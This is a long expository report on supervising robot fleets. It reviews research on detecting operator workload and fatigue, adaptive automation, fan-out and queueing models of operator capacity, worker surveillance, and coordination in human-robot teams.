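Waiting for several alarms in a row can reduce false alarms, but it helps less when the detector's errors tend to repeat. If errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. In that case, if overload were present at 5% of checks and lasted through all three, 97% of triple alarms would be real. Teo and colleagues' system assessed the last two minutes of data every 30 seconds and triggered help after three high results in a row. Successive samples shared three quarters of their data, so an error in one was likely to recur in the next.

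The system triggered help for 15 of the 62 students in a run where they had to do both tasks for the last ten minutes, and for 10 of the 62 in a run with only the map, where it should not have triggered at all. Requiring three in a row evidently didn't prevent false alarms.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if responding to a false alarm does little harm. Horvitz's rule for acting on a guess justifies helping when an alarm is real 32% of the time, as long as unwanted help does less than about half as much harm as wanted help does good. Marking the most urgent robot on the screen would probably pass that test, but taking the joystick from an operator while she eases a robot off a ledge would not.

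### Measuring, acting and measuring again

A closed-loop system, such as a thermostat, adjusts itself according to the results of its own actions. In the van, the software might measure the operator's pupils and blinks and use them to estimate her workload on an invented scale from 0 to 100. If the estimate is above a threshold of 70, the software changes the work, for example by driving robot three itself. It then measures her again to check whether the change was enough.

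A single threshold can make such a loop oscillate. Suppose her workload is 80, and handing over robot three lowers it by 25 points. The software takes over the robot, and her workload falls to 55. Since this is below the threshold of 70, the software gives the robot back. Her workload returns to 80, and the software takes over again. If it checks every 30 seconds, control of the robot switches every 30 seconds.

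The usual fix is to use separate thresholds for starting and stopping help, which engineers call hysteresis. If help starts above 70 and stops only below 40, the robot keeps driving when the estimate is 55. When the radio goes quiet, the operator's estimated workload falls another 20 points to 35, and she resumes driving. That raises the estimate to 60, which is too low to start help again. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the effect of the help on the estimate. If help stopped below 60 instead of 40, an estimate of 55 would end it immediately and the oscillation would return.

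Averaging makes a loop steadier but slower. If the operator's workload jumps from 40 to 100, a two-minute average takes one minute to reach 70. Waiting for three high results at 30-second intervals adds another minute, and by then a robot on a wet slab could be in the gap.

A system's response to overload can also worsen or prolong it. In the study by Teo and colleagues, the system helped students by beeping at every change on the map. When the beeps began, measured workload rose slightly among students who had not triggered them. A system that added more beeps as workload rose might therefore keep adding them. Aygun and colleagues describe another problem, in which robots stop whenever a person is overloaded. The people then have to look for damage themselves, which keeps them overloaded and the robots stopped.

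### When the remedy is wrong

An operator's heart rate can be low because she is rested and has little to do, or because she is exhausted. In the study by Aich and colleagues, controllers' average heart rate fell from 83.8 beats a minute before their shifts to 80.9 after. The researchers say this could reflect disengagement, the time of day, recovery or less anticipation as the shift ended. Software that treats a low heart rate as spare capacity might give the operator another robot to supervise. That could help a bored operator, but one who has been awake for 22 hours needs someone to relieve her.

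The opposite mistake is to take slow responses as a sign of overload and remove some of her work. Removing work helps if three robots have just jammed, but not if passive fatigue is slowing her down.

Some methods could unintentionally confuse overload with fatigue. The software of Aygun and colleagues squares the difference between the measured and predicted pupil size, so it treats a pupil much smaller than predicted the same as one much larger. Effort widens the pupils, but drowsiness can shrink them, so in principle both could set off the same alarm. Separate measures of blinking and gaze might distinguish the two, though the 56% accuracy in Ficarella's experiment is a poor basis for acting on them. Adding the time since the operator last slept and the number of jammed robots would probably help more, and neither requires the operator to wear a sensor.

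Even a correct estimate of effort may not be enough to decide how a machine should adapt. In Chanel's firefighting missions, the robot switched at random between driving itself and being driven by a person. It put out more fires when driving itself in low-scoring missions, but more when a person drove it in high-scoring missions. People's hearts also beat faster in the high-scoring missions. A controller that took over whenever the operator's heart rate was high would therefore often have taken control from the people who were doing best.

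### Does acting on the estimate help?

The fairest test gives everyone the same help and varies only its timing. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published such an experiment in 2007. People supervised simulated uninhabited aircraft while a neural network classified their workload from physiological signals. They performed better when help came as the network detected high workload than when it came at random times or not at all. This timed help worked better when the researchers set the trigger for each person than when they used a group average. The experiment is the most direct evidence that timing help by a person's state can matter, although it covered only one simulated task.

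Teo and colleagues also compared two kinds of timing, but which one students got depended on their own signals. Those who reached the workload threshold within ten minutes got the beeps from that point until the end of the run. The others got them for the last five minutes. The table shows how many map changes students identified correctly when they had both tasks.

| | Without beeps | With beeps | Gain |
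|---|---|---|---|
| High workload triggered the beeps (15 students) | 38.8% | 55.9% | 17.1 points |
| The beeps came at a fixed time (47 students) | 43.7% | 52.2% | 8.5 points |

The gain was twice as large when high workload triggered the beeps. But that group started lower, which left more room for improvement, and people with an unusually bad first score tend to do better next time anyway. The beeps could also start during the first five minutes of the run, when students had only the map to watch, so some of the triggered group's results may include easier minutes. (The paper also gives a figure of 67.8% with beeps for 43 of the 47 students in the second row, which is incompatible with 52.2% for all 47. The same figure appears for the run with one task, so it is probably a copying error.)

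The beeps also led students to misidentify the type of change more often and to find fewer of the armed people in the video. When students had only the map to watch, false alarms rose from 0.9 to 1.6 per student in the triggered group but fell in the other group. Help triggered by a false alarm from the detector therefore seems to have done some harm.

Petousakis and colleagues wanted to prevent badly timed handovers, because the earlier controller by Chiou and colleagues could give a struggling robot back to an operator who was busy with something else. Their new controller added an overriding rule that the robot drives itself when the operator has turned away from the screen. Eight people explored a simulated area once with each controller while judging whether pairs of shapes were identical or mirror images. At one point, while the operator was working on the shapes, the researchers made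 the robot's sensors unreliable. The older controller then handed control back to the operators, which frustrated some of them, while the new one kept the robot driving itself.

With the camera, people gave 8.5 correct answers on the shapes instead of 7.6, and rated their workload at 30.4 on NASA-TLX instead of 34.9. They took about four minutes to explore the area with either controller. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the study shows that the idea is workable but not that it improves performance. The rule would also fail if the operator in the van fell asleep facing her screens.

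The test by Aygun and colleagues had larger effects. Pairs of people worked with two robots on a simulated space station, where power tubes kept getting damaged. A person had to switch a damaged tube off from the hallway, a robot had to repair it, and a person had to switch it back on. Meanwhile, the people marked rock formations on a map from spoken reports. Normally, the robots patrolled the station's three wings and announced which wing had a damaged tube. When either person's pupil signal passed that person's threshold, the robots changed their behaviour for 30 seconds. During that time, a robot that found a damaged tube named it, waited beside it and reminded the people to switch it off. While it waited, it could miss damage elsewhere.

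| Average per ten-minute run | Ordinary robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes broken for good | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Station health at the end | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Rock formations marked correctly | 16.6 | 20.2 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and each pair worked under both conditions, in varying order. The adaptive robots clearly helped, but it is less clear that the pupil signal did, because the robots spent 80% of their time in the adaptive mode. A robot that always named the tube and waited beside it might have done as well. Aygun and colleagues argue that it would have done worse because people would not have heard about damage elsewhere, which is plausible but untested. They also excluded three pairs whose signal never passed the threshold in the adaptive run, so the results cover only pairs whose signal did. Technical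 problems removed another eight of the original 24 pairs, leaving 13.

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared help based on the operator's state with help based on the task. Thirty people used a pair of robot arms to pick up blocks and test tubes. Ten had no help, ten had help based on the positions of objects, and ten had help based on an estimate of their emotional state. Software made this estimate from facial video, heart signals and arm movements. If the estimated probability that the person was frustrated, stressed, tired or sad stayed above a threshold for one second, a robot arm made the next movement by itself. After an episode of help ended, another could start only after a minimum interval. Afterwards, people watched recordings of themselves and labelled how they had felt.

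| | No help | Help based on the task | Help based on state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused or happy | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Neutral | 29.9% | 19.6% | 9.9% |
| Frustrated, stressed, tired or sad | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Share of the test-tube rack task completed | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Liang and colleagues emphasise that the share of focused or happy labels was 39.7% higher with state-based help than with none. Compared with task-based help, the share was only 11% higher, and negative states were slightly more common. The group given state-based help completed the least of the rack task, the hardest of the three tasks, but reported the strongest sense of control. With ten people per group and no significance tests, any of these differences could be due to chance.

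The detector is also unlikely to explain the benefits, because it matched people's own labels only 26% of the time. People were focused for most of the task, so a program that always answered "focused" would have done better. Participants also overlooked the on-screen messages that announced help, and some had minor conflicts with the arms.

There is fairly good evidence that machines can detect high workload better than chance, at least in people they have been calibrated on and in conditions like those of the calibration. There is less evidence that acting on the estimate improves performance, and most of it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the timing of the help or from the help itself. None of these experiments deliberately deprived anyone of sleep, so they offer almost no evidence on whether adaptive help can compensate for fatigue. A better experiment would compare no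 help, constant help, help at random times and help triggered by the detector, with the same total amount of help in the last two. It would also include people who had been awake all night.

### Is this surveillance?

The equipment in Liang's study included a camera pointed at the operator's face, a heart sensor on each forearm and a radar unit aimed at the chest to measure breathing. An employer who installed it would learn things about a worker that no supervisor could see by watching her. She might find it hard to refuse, even if monitoring were officially voluntary. Aich and colleagues say researchers must settle questions including consent, control of the data and the risk of punitive use before anyone monitors controllers continuously. But they also suggest showing risk scores to supervisors, screening controllers before shifts, and using stored scores to reconstruct a controller's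 condition after an incident, which are the uses that workers have most reason to fear.

One reply is that some loss of the operator's privacy can be justified because other people's lives, such as those of passengers or trapped survivors, depend on her being awake. The strength of this argument depends on the evidence that monitoring prevents harm, and so far there is little.

A stronger reply is that a closed-loop system doesn't have to keep a record. The software needs only the last few minutes of data to decide whether to help, and can then delete them without showing them to anyone. This protects the operator's privacy well, but it prevents investigators from using the data after an incident. An employer has to choose between privacy and investigation before installing the sensors, because a promise of privacy gives operators little protection if managers can withdraw it after an accident.

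Designers can also choose less intrusive measurements. Petousakis and colleagues preferred a webcam partly because it avoids sensors on the body, though filming someone's face for a whole shift is intrusive in another way. Measuring the robot's progress, as the earlier controller did, collects no data on the operator's heart or eyes. Aich and colleagues argue for scores whose calculation people can inspect, but one of the five inputs to their own index was a stress score calculated with the watch manufacturer's secret formula. The stress score followed heart rate so closely that it added almost no information, and they recommend dropping or replacing it.

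False alarms are another reason to keep the data away from anyone who could discipline the operator. If only 32% of overload alarms are real, most entries in her file would be wrong. She might also learn to hide her tiredness, which would make the monitoring less useful. In the van, the software could alert her first and let her dismiss the alarm. It would call for a relief operator only if she didn't respond, and would need to report only that nobody is answering at the controls.

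## How many machines can one person supervise?

All night at the collapsed building, robots wait for help because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that they need her. An alarm that nobody answers is an extreme case of this. Each extra robot makes such waits more likely. Suppose the site commander wants to add three spare robots to the operator's four. Whether she can supervise seven depends on how often each robot needs her, how long she takes to help it, and what happens to it while it waits.

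### Fan-out

The usual estimate of fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working effectively, uses two measurements that the roboticists Olsen and Goodrich introduced in 2003. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person takes to bring it back to that level.

Suppose each robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's time. When she finishes with robot one, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again, which is enough to serve six others. She can therefore keep seven robots going. In general,

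fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that the formula assumes requests come one at a time and get an immediate answer. It also assumes that the operator is never idle while a robot needs her and that she always picks the right robot. The formula uses averages, and it assumes that the robots are identical and work independently.

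An operator searching rubble can't keep to this schedule for long, because it has no slack. Seven robots that each need 20 seconds of attention fill the whole 140-second cycle. If two robots get stuck in the same minute, one has to wait, and if the operator spends ten seconds on the radio, every robot after that gets its turn ten seconds late.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put waiting into the formula. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits while she turns to it and works out what is wrong, which they count as part of the interaction time. They add the other waits to the interaction time:

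fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If waiting and reorientation add 20 seconds to each service, fan-out falls from 7 to 120/40 + 1, or 4.

Cummings and Mitchell estimated the waits with a simulation in which one person supervised four uninhabited aircraft on an attack mission. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because of problems the operator hadn't noticed. Even when the aircraft were so automated that the operator handled only exceptions, unnoticed problems lowered fan-out by 36%.

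The corrected formula is still rough. Reorientation takes up the operator's time, but a robot's wait in the queue doesn't, because she is serving another robot meanwhile. The wait also depends on the number of robots, which the formula is supposed to predict. Cummings and Mitchell offer their result as an upper limit, not as a forecast of how many vehicles someone could actually control.

### A test with two to eight robots

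Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, checked such estimates against people's actual performance. Twelve participants used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a substitute for identifying something on video. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

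People collected more objects as the number of robots increased, up to six. They also lost more robots in teams of six and eight than in teams of two and four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. Crandall and Cummings then tried to predict this range with four methods, each time using data from only one team size.

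| Method | Estimated fan-out |
|---|---|
| Average number of robots active at once | Rose with the size of the team measured; about 4 from the eight-robot team |
| Neglect time / interaction time + 1 | Also rose; in the right range only from the six- and eight-robot teams |
| The same with waiting time added | Fairly consistent, but too low |
| How well robots perform with and without attention | 3 from the two-, four- and eight-robot teams, 5 from the six-robot team |

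The second method failed because neglect time changed with the size of the team. Interaction time was only 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. But people with two robots used their spare time to correct routes that looked odd, which cut the neglect periods short. With eight robots, they left each one alone until it reached its goal, and they sent robots deeper into the maze, so the trips took longer. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the operator is, and a designer who measures it with two robots will underestimate what the operator could do with six.

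Crandall and Cummings got better results from a simulation that used the full spread of times instead of averages and included how people chose the next robot, which they did less well as the team grew. The simulation was fairly accurate, if slightly pessimistic, for the team size it was built on, and least reliable when predicting large teams from data on two robots. These results favor testing people with a fleet close to the intended size. Even then, a simulated robot that always knows its exact position will need less help than a real one in rubble.

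### The operator as a queue

Queueing theory explains why robots wait even when the operator has time to spare. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and join a single line, and the operator handles them one at a time. The time each request takes to handle is also random. Utilisation is the fraction of time she is busy.

A new request has to wait for all the requests already there, including the one she is working on. Call the mean service time *s*, the utilisation *u* and the mean wait *W*. Each request stays in the system for *W* + *s* on average, so the average number there is the arrival rate times (*W* + *s*). Each of these takes *s* on average to clear. (This includes the one in progress, because in this model a service that has already lasted a while is no closer to ending.) The arrival rate times *s* is simply *u*, so

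*W* = *u*(*W* + *s*), which gives *W* = *su*/(1 − *u*)

With services of 30 seconds on average, the waits are:

| Utilisation | A request arrives every | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 43 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 80% | 38 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 90% | 33 seconds | 270 seconds |

An operator cannot use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. If no robot needs her for two minutes and then three need her at once, the third still has to wait while she helps the other two. At 50% utilisation she usually clears the queue before the next group of requests arrives, but at 90% she often doesn't, and the new requests have to wait behind the old ones.

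Mean waits also depend on how much service times vary. If every service took exactly 30 seconds, the mean waits would be half as long as those in the table. If most took five seconds and a few took several minutes, the waits would be longer. In simulations for an MIT doctoral thesis, *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme (2009) found that waits grew noticeably once service times differed by more than 40%.

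The formula also shows how much longer robots would wait for a slower operator. Suppose tiredness makes each service 20% longer, 36 seconds instead of 30. An operator at 50% utilisation would rise to 60%, and the mean wait would grow from 30 seconds to 54, which is a nuisance. An operator at 70% would rise to 84%, and the mean wait would grow from 70 seconds to 189, which could be long enough to lose a robot. These figures are calculated, not measured, and Nehme left the effects of fatigue and training on individual operators to later work.

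The simple model overestimates waits for a small fleet because a robot that is already waiting makes no new requests. The next table accounts for this, using the earlier averages of 120 seconds alone and 20 seconds of service but letting both vary at random.

| Robots | Operator busy | Mean wait before service | Robots working alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 11 seconds | 3.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 16 seconds | 3.8 |
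| 6 | 74% | 23 seconds | 4.4 |
| 7 | 81% | 32 seconds | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 69 seconds | 5.7 |

On a perfect schedule, seven robots would keep the operator busy all the time, and six would always be working. With random timing, she is idle for almost a fifth of the night and fewer than five robots are working. Each added robot contributes less than the one before, with no sudden drop at the eighth. Going from seven robots to ten adds less than one working robot and more than doubles the wait for the operator. If the operator in the van takes the commander's three spare robots, her fleet does about 50% more work, but each robot that needs her waits three times as long. The longer wait may be acceptable for a robot that stops when it gets lost, but not for one that is sliding toward a gap.

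### The 70% limit

Designers often quote 70% utilisation as the maximum for an operator. Cummings and Mitchell, citing earlier studies, state that performance is significantly worse above that level, and Nehme uses it as a design limit on similar grounds. The queueing formula has no such threshold. With 30-second services, the mean wait rises smoothly from 56 seconds at 65% utilisation to 90 seconds at 75%. If there is a real limit near 70%, it must come from how being busy affects people.

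The best evidence here comes from *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010), in which 74 people supervised simulated vehicles. Higher utilisation went with longer waits caused by inattention. Nehme's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each participant supervised five vehicles for ten minutes, sent them to places of interest and searched their video for objects such as a swimming pool or a car. Occasionally a danger zone appeared across a vehicle's path. Avoiding these zones was the most urgent task, so Nehme used the time people took to reroute the vehicle as a measure of how quickly they noticed.

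In the experiment, people supervising five identical drones reacted more slowly at 70–80% and 80–90% utilisation than at 60–70%. With the two mixed fleets, reactions clearly slowed only at 80–90%. Scores for the search task were highest at 60–70% and fell at 70–80% and again at 80–90%. Performance therefore gets worse somewhere above 70%, and the evidence for a decline is stronger above 80%.

There are two reasons not to apply the 70% figure to other jobs. First, Nehme counted people as busy only while they were using the controls, so someone at 70% may have spent much of the remaining time watching the screen. A designer who counts monitoring as work would need a different limit. Second, utilisation depended partly on how people worked. Someone who searches slowly is busier and will probably find less, even if being busy does no harm in itself.

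Donmez and colleagues then added the link between utilisation and inattention to a simulation of the operator, which made it better at reproducing the data and predicting results for other fleets. Nehme shows why, using data from an earlier maze experiment with two to eight robots. A simulation in which operators noticed everything immediately predicted scores that were too high for teams of four, six and eight robots. In the version that fitted best, operators noticed problems promptly between 30% and 70% utilisation and more slowly outside that range. But Nehme chose the size of the delay to fit the same data, so the better fit is not an independent test.

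A later prediction was a fairer test. The simulation predicted that removing one of five identical drones would shorten the waits, but that people would find one to two fewer objects. Nehme then tested 14 people with four drones. Compared with the earlier group, their waits were 19.7 seconds shorter and their utilisation was 5.3 percentage points lower, so the simulation correctly predicted the direction of both changes. But they found 1.5 more objects. That difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that four drones are better than five. It suggests that the fifth drone contributed little, and that the simulation still underestimated how much overloading people harms their performance.

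Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found something similar in a simulation of several operators sharing robots. The operators seemed to be more effective when they worked below their maximum capacity. A planner can reasonably treat 70% as a warning that waits are about to grow quickly. The evidence that it is a safe limit is weak, especially for someone in the fifteenth hour of a shift, because the participants were fresh and worked for only ten minutes.

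### Too little to do

Nehme also assumed in the simulation that people notice problems more slowly when they have very little to do, based on an old theory that performance is best at a middle level of arousal. The experimental evidence for this was mixed. With one of the mixed fleets, people reacted more slowly at 30–40% utilisation than at 40–70%, but with the other they reacted faster at 30–40% than at 60–70%. Few participants were ever that idle, and ten minutes is barely long enough for people to become bored.

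Longer missions are a better guide to how many machines one person can supervise. In simulated missions that lasted hours and gave the operator little to do, people spent much of their time distracted, and their attention declined from hour to hour, as one would expect from passive fatigue. The best performers kept their attention on the screens, some by concentrating intensely and others by deliberately alternating between the mission and other things.

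People with too little to do may also create work. The participants with two robots in the maze kept changing routes that the robots could have handled alone. This kept them involved, which may have helped them notice problems, but it also made their utilisation a poor measure of how much attention the robots needed. An operator who is busy 50% of the time may be in a comfortable middle range with no room for more robots, or she may have room because her robots need only 20% of her time and she spends the other 30% on unnecessary interventions.

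### Mixed fleets

Fan-out assumes identical machines, but a real team might combine small robots in the rubble with a drone overhead. A mixed fleet has no single fan-out, so it is easier to add up the share of the operator's time each machine needs. A machine with interaction time *IT* and neglect time *NT* needs *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*) of her time. If the total exceeds 1, she can't keep up even with a perfect schedule.

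Nehme and Cummings simulated four teams of three vehicles, all with an interaction time of ten seconds. The operator's share of time in the table is calculated from their figures.

| Team | Neglect times (seconds) | Average neglect time | Operator's time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three aircraft taking pictures | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 43% |
| One aircraft replaced by a boat | 30, 60, 60 | 50 | 54% |
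| One aircraft relaying radio signals | 60, 60, 120 | 80 | 36% |
| A boat, a camera aircraft and a relay | 30, 60, 120 | 70 | 47% |

The last team has a longer average neglect time than the first but needs more attention, because the boat needs help so often. Averaging therefore hides the machine that takes up most of the operator's time.

How often she checks each machine can matter more than the mix of machines. If she returns to each of the three identical aircraft after half its neglect time, just to be sure, the share of her time they take rises from 43% to 75%. In the simulation, such micromanagement raised utilisation, and performance fell as utilisation rose. This result follows partly from Nehme and Cummings's assumption that a very busy operator loses track of the situation. The simulation had no human participants, so it could not test that assumption.

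In Nehme's later experiment, people with five identical drones found a smaller share of the available objects than people with three drones and two slow underwater vehicles. But the slower vehicles also sent fewer requests, so the mixed fleet was less work. This fits Nehme and Cummings's conclusion that a mixed fleet helps or harms mainly by changing utilisation. Mixing also has a drawback of its own, since people need time to adjust when they switch between different kinds of vehicle or task.

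### Cars, drones and swarms

Operators of driverless cars publish ratios that look far higher than any in these experiments. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars were receiving assistance 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, an assistant would be busy between 30% of the time (15 cars at 2%) and 80% of the time (20 cars at 4%). Each assistant therefore covers 15 to 20 cars but is helping, on average, fewer than one at any moment.

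Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. If all the cars were on the road at once and each needed help more than 1.6% of the time, the assistants would be busy more than 70% of the time. A company can raise the number of cars per assistant by adding cars that rarely need help, without the assistants handling more requests. Their workload depends on how much of the time the cars need help and how long each request takes.

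Such ratios are possible because remote assistants mostly answer questions from cars that can stop or keep driving on their own. The person in the van also drives robots that are stuck, and some of those robots can't wait. Averages are also a poor guide to the worst hour, because an assistant who is idle most of the day can still be far too busy when many requests arrive at once. The queueing model assumes that requests are independent, but if a power cut knocks out the traffic lights in one district, dozens of cars may request help within a minute.

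The limit for drones may be legal. ASSURE (2021), a US research alliance on drone safety, said a federal rule limited commercial and public-safety operators by prohibiting one person from operating several aircraft at once. A low number of drones per pilot under such a rule does not show how many a pilot could supervise.

At the other extreme, one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots in a mock city during field exercises for OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors. It briefly exceeded their overload threshold at times, but the commander still completed the missions. The commander gave orders to groups and left the individual robots to carry them out, much as participants did with 200 simulated searchers in Hardin and Goodrich's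 study. If each order moves 20 robots, a commander with 100 robots has five groups to supervise, which is within the range that people managed in the maze. The exercises show that a trained commander can work this way for a whole mission. However, the workload estimates depend on a kind of sensor that often assesses people incorrectly, and a commander who completes a mission may still have missed individual robots that needed help.

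## How does work spread across a team of people and machines?

The site commander could put a second operator in the van instead of giving the first one more robots. Two people can give the robots twice as much attention, but they have to agree on who handles which robot, pass on what they find and avoid giving one robot contradictory orders. The time and attention this takes is called the coordination cost.

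A simple calculation shows how this cost can overtake the gain. Suppose each member of a team spends 10% of their time coordinating with each of the others. A team of *n* people then does

*n*(1 − 0.1(*n* − 1))

times as much work as one person alone. That is 1.8 times for two people, 2.4 for three and 3.0 for five. A sixth person adds nothing, and a seventh lowers the total to 2.8. Real teams avoid some of this by sending messages through a leader, who may then become a bottleneck. A machine adds to the cost in the same way if everyone has to keep checking on it.

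### Splitting the robots or sharing them

In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci (2009) asked whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. They extended the queueing model of a single operator to simulate a team. In the model, events arrive from outside, and a rule assigns each one to an operator based on the team's structure and the current situation. To build and check the simulation, they had three-person teams control simulated vehicles under two team structures and two event rates. The simulation reproduced the results in all four conditions, but they wanted more data before trusting its predictions.

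The allocation rule matters because an operator whose robots are all working can't help a busy colleague if each has a separate set. For two equally fast operators who share one queue, the mean wait falls from *su*/(1 − *u*) to

*W* = *su*²/(1 − *u*²)

where *s* is the mean service time and *u* is the fraction of time each operator is busy. Sharing loses this advantage if the operators have to talk before each service. The last column shows how much talk cancels the gain when a service takes 30 seconds on average.

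| Each operator busy | Mean wait, robots split | Mean wait, robots shared | Talk per request that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 29 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 80% | 120 seconds | 53 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 90% | 270 seconds | 128 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

Busy teams therefore have the most to gain from sharing but the least time to talk. The time available for talking is even shorter than calculated, because the calculation counts only one operator's time and a conversation takes up both operators' time.

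Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared divided and shared control of robots with 24 pairs of people, most of them strangers. Each pair had 24 simulated robots that explored a disaster area on their own. The people had to spot victims on the video and mark them on a map. In half the pairs, each person had 12 robots. In the other half, both people could see and drive all 24. Every pair did three 25-minute sessions.

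| Average per session | Robots split | Robots shared |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent talking (seconds) | 53 | 178 |
| Number of exchanges | 9.5 | 31.2 |
| Time spent driving robots by hand (seconds) | 1,167 | 1,055 |
| Marks deleted from the map | 6.0 | 8.3 |

Pairs who shared talked for about two minutes longer and found no more victims, but they reported lower workload on NASA-TLX, especially less effort and frustration. The difference was clearest for the member of each pair with the higher workload. The two members also differed more in how many victims they found, which suggests that the stronger one was doing some of the weaker one's work.

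Among the pairs who shared robots, those who talked more made fewer errors. Talking may have helped them catch each other's mistakes, but more careful pairs may simply talk more. The amount of talk varied widely, and some pairs said nothing. Others reduced the effort of coordinating by dividing the robots in advance, by number or by location, and departing from the plan when one of them got busy. The screen also helped by labelling any robot that a teammate was driving.

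### Back-up

Back-up behaviour means one team member helping another do their job, for example by taking over work from an overloaded teammate or correcting their mistake. The helper has to notice the problem and have access to the work. Splitting the robots between two operators rules out most back-up, since neither can drive the other's robots.

Gao and colleagues used a simulation to find out when back-up is worthwhile. After it reproduced the results of their experiment, they changed the conditions. In one test, they made one of the two operators take two to six times as long over each request. The slow operator was busy for about three times as long as the other when the robots were split between them, but only about one and a half times as long when they shared the robots, because the faster operator then took more of the requests. The number of missed victims also rose more slowly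 with sharing.

In another test, one operator sometimes ignored new requests for five seconds when idle, which resembles fatigue that reduces willingness to work more than the ability to do it. When the two operators shared the robots, the other one had to do more. Splitting the robots between them balanced the work better if requests came evenly from both halves of the fleet, while sharing was better if most came from one half. Gao and colleagues concluded that backing up a teammate helps only when the load is uneven. They cite earlier research which found that it can do harm when the load is even, because helpers neglect their own tasks. Machines can have the same problem, as when the robots in the study by Aygun and colleagues waited beside a broken tube.

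These results favour sharing if one person in the van has been awake for 22 hours and the other has just slept. But sharing could also hide the tired operator's condition. If the rested operator quietly takes most of the requests, the team's performance may look normal until the rested operator is overloaded too.

A robot could also back up its operator. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, programmed a robot to take over the search when the operator was searching badly. The robot tracked how much of its surroundings the operator had looked at, whether they had found a victim, and whether they were still searching the same area or moving on. It used this information to decide at each step whether to follow the operator's command or act by itself. For example, it might leave for a new area if the operator stayed too long in one that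 was already well searched.

Jiang and Odom tested this with simulated operators in a simulated area of about 60 by 60 metres containing ten victims. The "novice" drove in random directions, the "expert" knew where the victims were, and the "intermediate" operator behaved like each of them half the time. Over 30 runs, the robot's interventions significantly improved the search for the novice and the intermediate operator but made no significant difference for the expert, from whom the robot rarely took control.

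The experiment shows that a robot can recognise poor searching and do better than random driving, but the robot measured neither workload nor fatigue, so it's still unclear whether it can help an overloaded person. Real operators might also take control back, as they did from the Birmingham controller, but the simulated operators didn't. Jiang and Odom say they still need to test the method with people.

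### What teammates need from one another

In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues published ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They started from joint activity, in which people depend on one another's actions and intend to work together. Partners must be able to predict and direct one another, and they need enough shared knowledge to interpret what the others do. Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned similar ideas into a method called coactive design. The designer works out how people and machines will depend on each other in each part of a task, then builds the machine to support this. The method's three main requirements are observability, predictability and directability.

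Each requirement affects workload. If a machine isn't observable, people need attention to work out what it is doing and what it will do next. Suppose the operator in the van looks at each of her four robots for three seconds every minute to guess its next move, which takes 20% of her time. If each screen showed the robot's next move and she could read it in one second, she would spend about 7%.

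If a robot isn't predictable, an operator can't safely look away even when she knows what it is doing now. She has to check it more often, which shortens its neglect time and reduces the number of robots she can supervise. Klein and colleagues noted that a machine becomes harder to predict as it adapts more to circumstances.

Directability determines how much work it takes to correct the robot. If the operator can tell the robot to pass a slab on the left, the correction takes a few seconds. If the robot accepts only a destination, she may have to steer it past the slab by hand.

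Meeting these requirements also takes attention, because somebody has to read every report a machine sends. Klein and colleagues listed limiting the effort of coordination as one of their challenges. A robot that announced every turn would be observable, but it would exhaust the people working with it. These are arguments about design, however, and the percentages above are invented. Experiments with an artificial team member give some evidence of what happens when it communicates poorly.

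### A synthetic pilot

Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and others tested a computer program as one of three crew members flying a simulated drone. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) covers the work from 2011 to 2016. The pilot, navigator and photographer communicated by text message. The program acted as the pilot and was a cognitive model, meaning that it imitated how people remember and decide.

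In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) compared three types of team. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes the conditions in this line of research. Some teams had three novices, others had two novices and an expert human pilot, and the rest had two novices and a synthetic pilot. A session lasted about six and a half hours.

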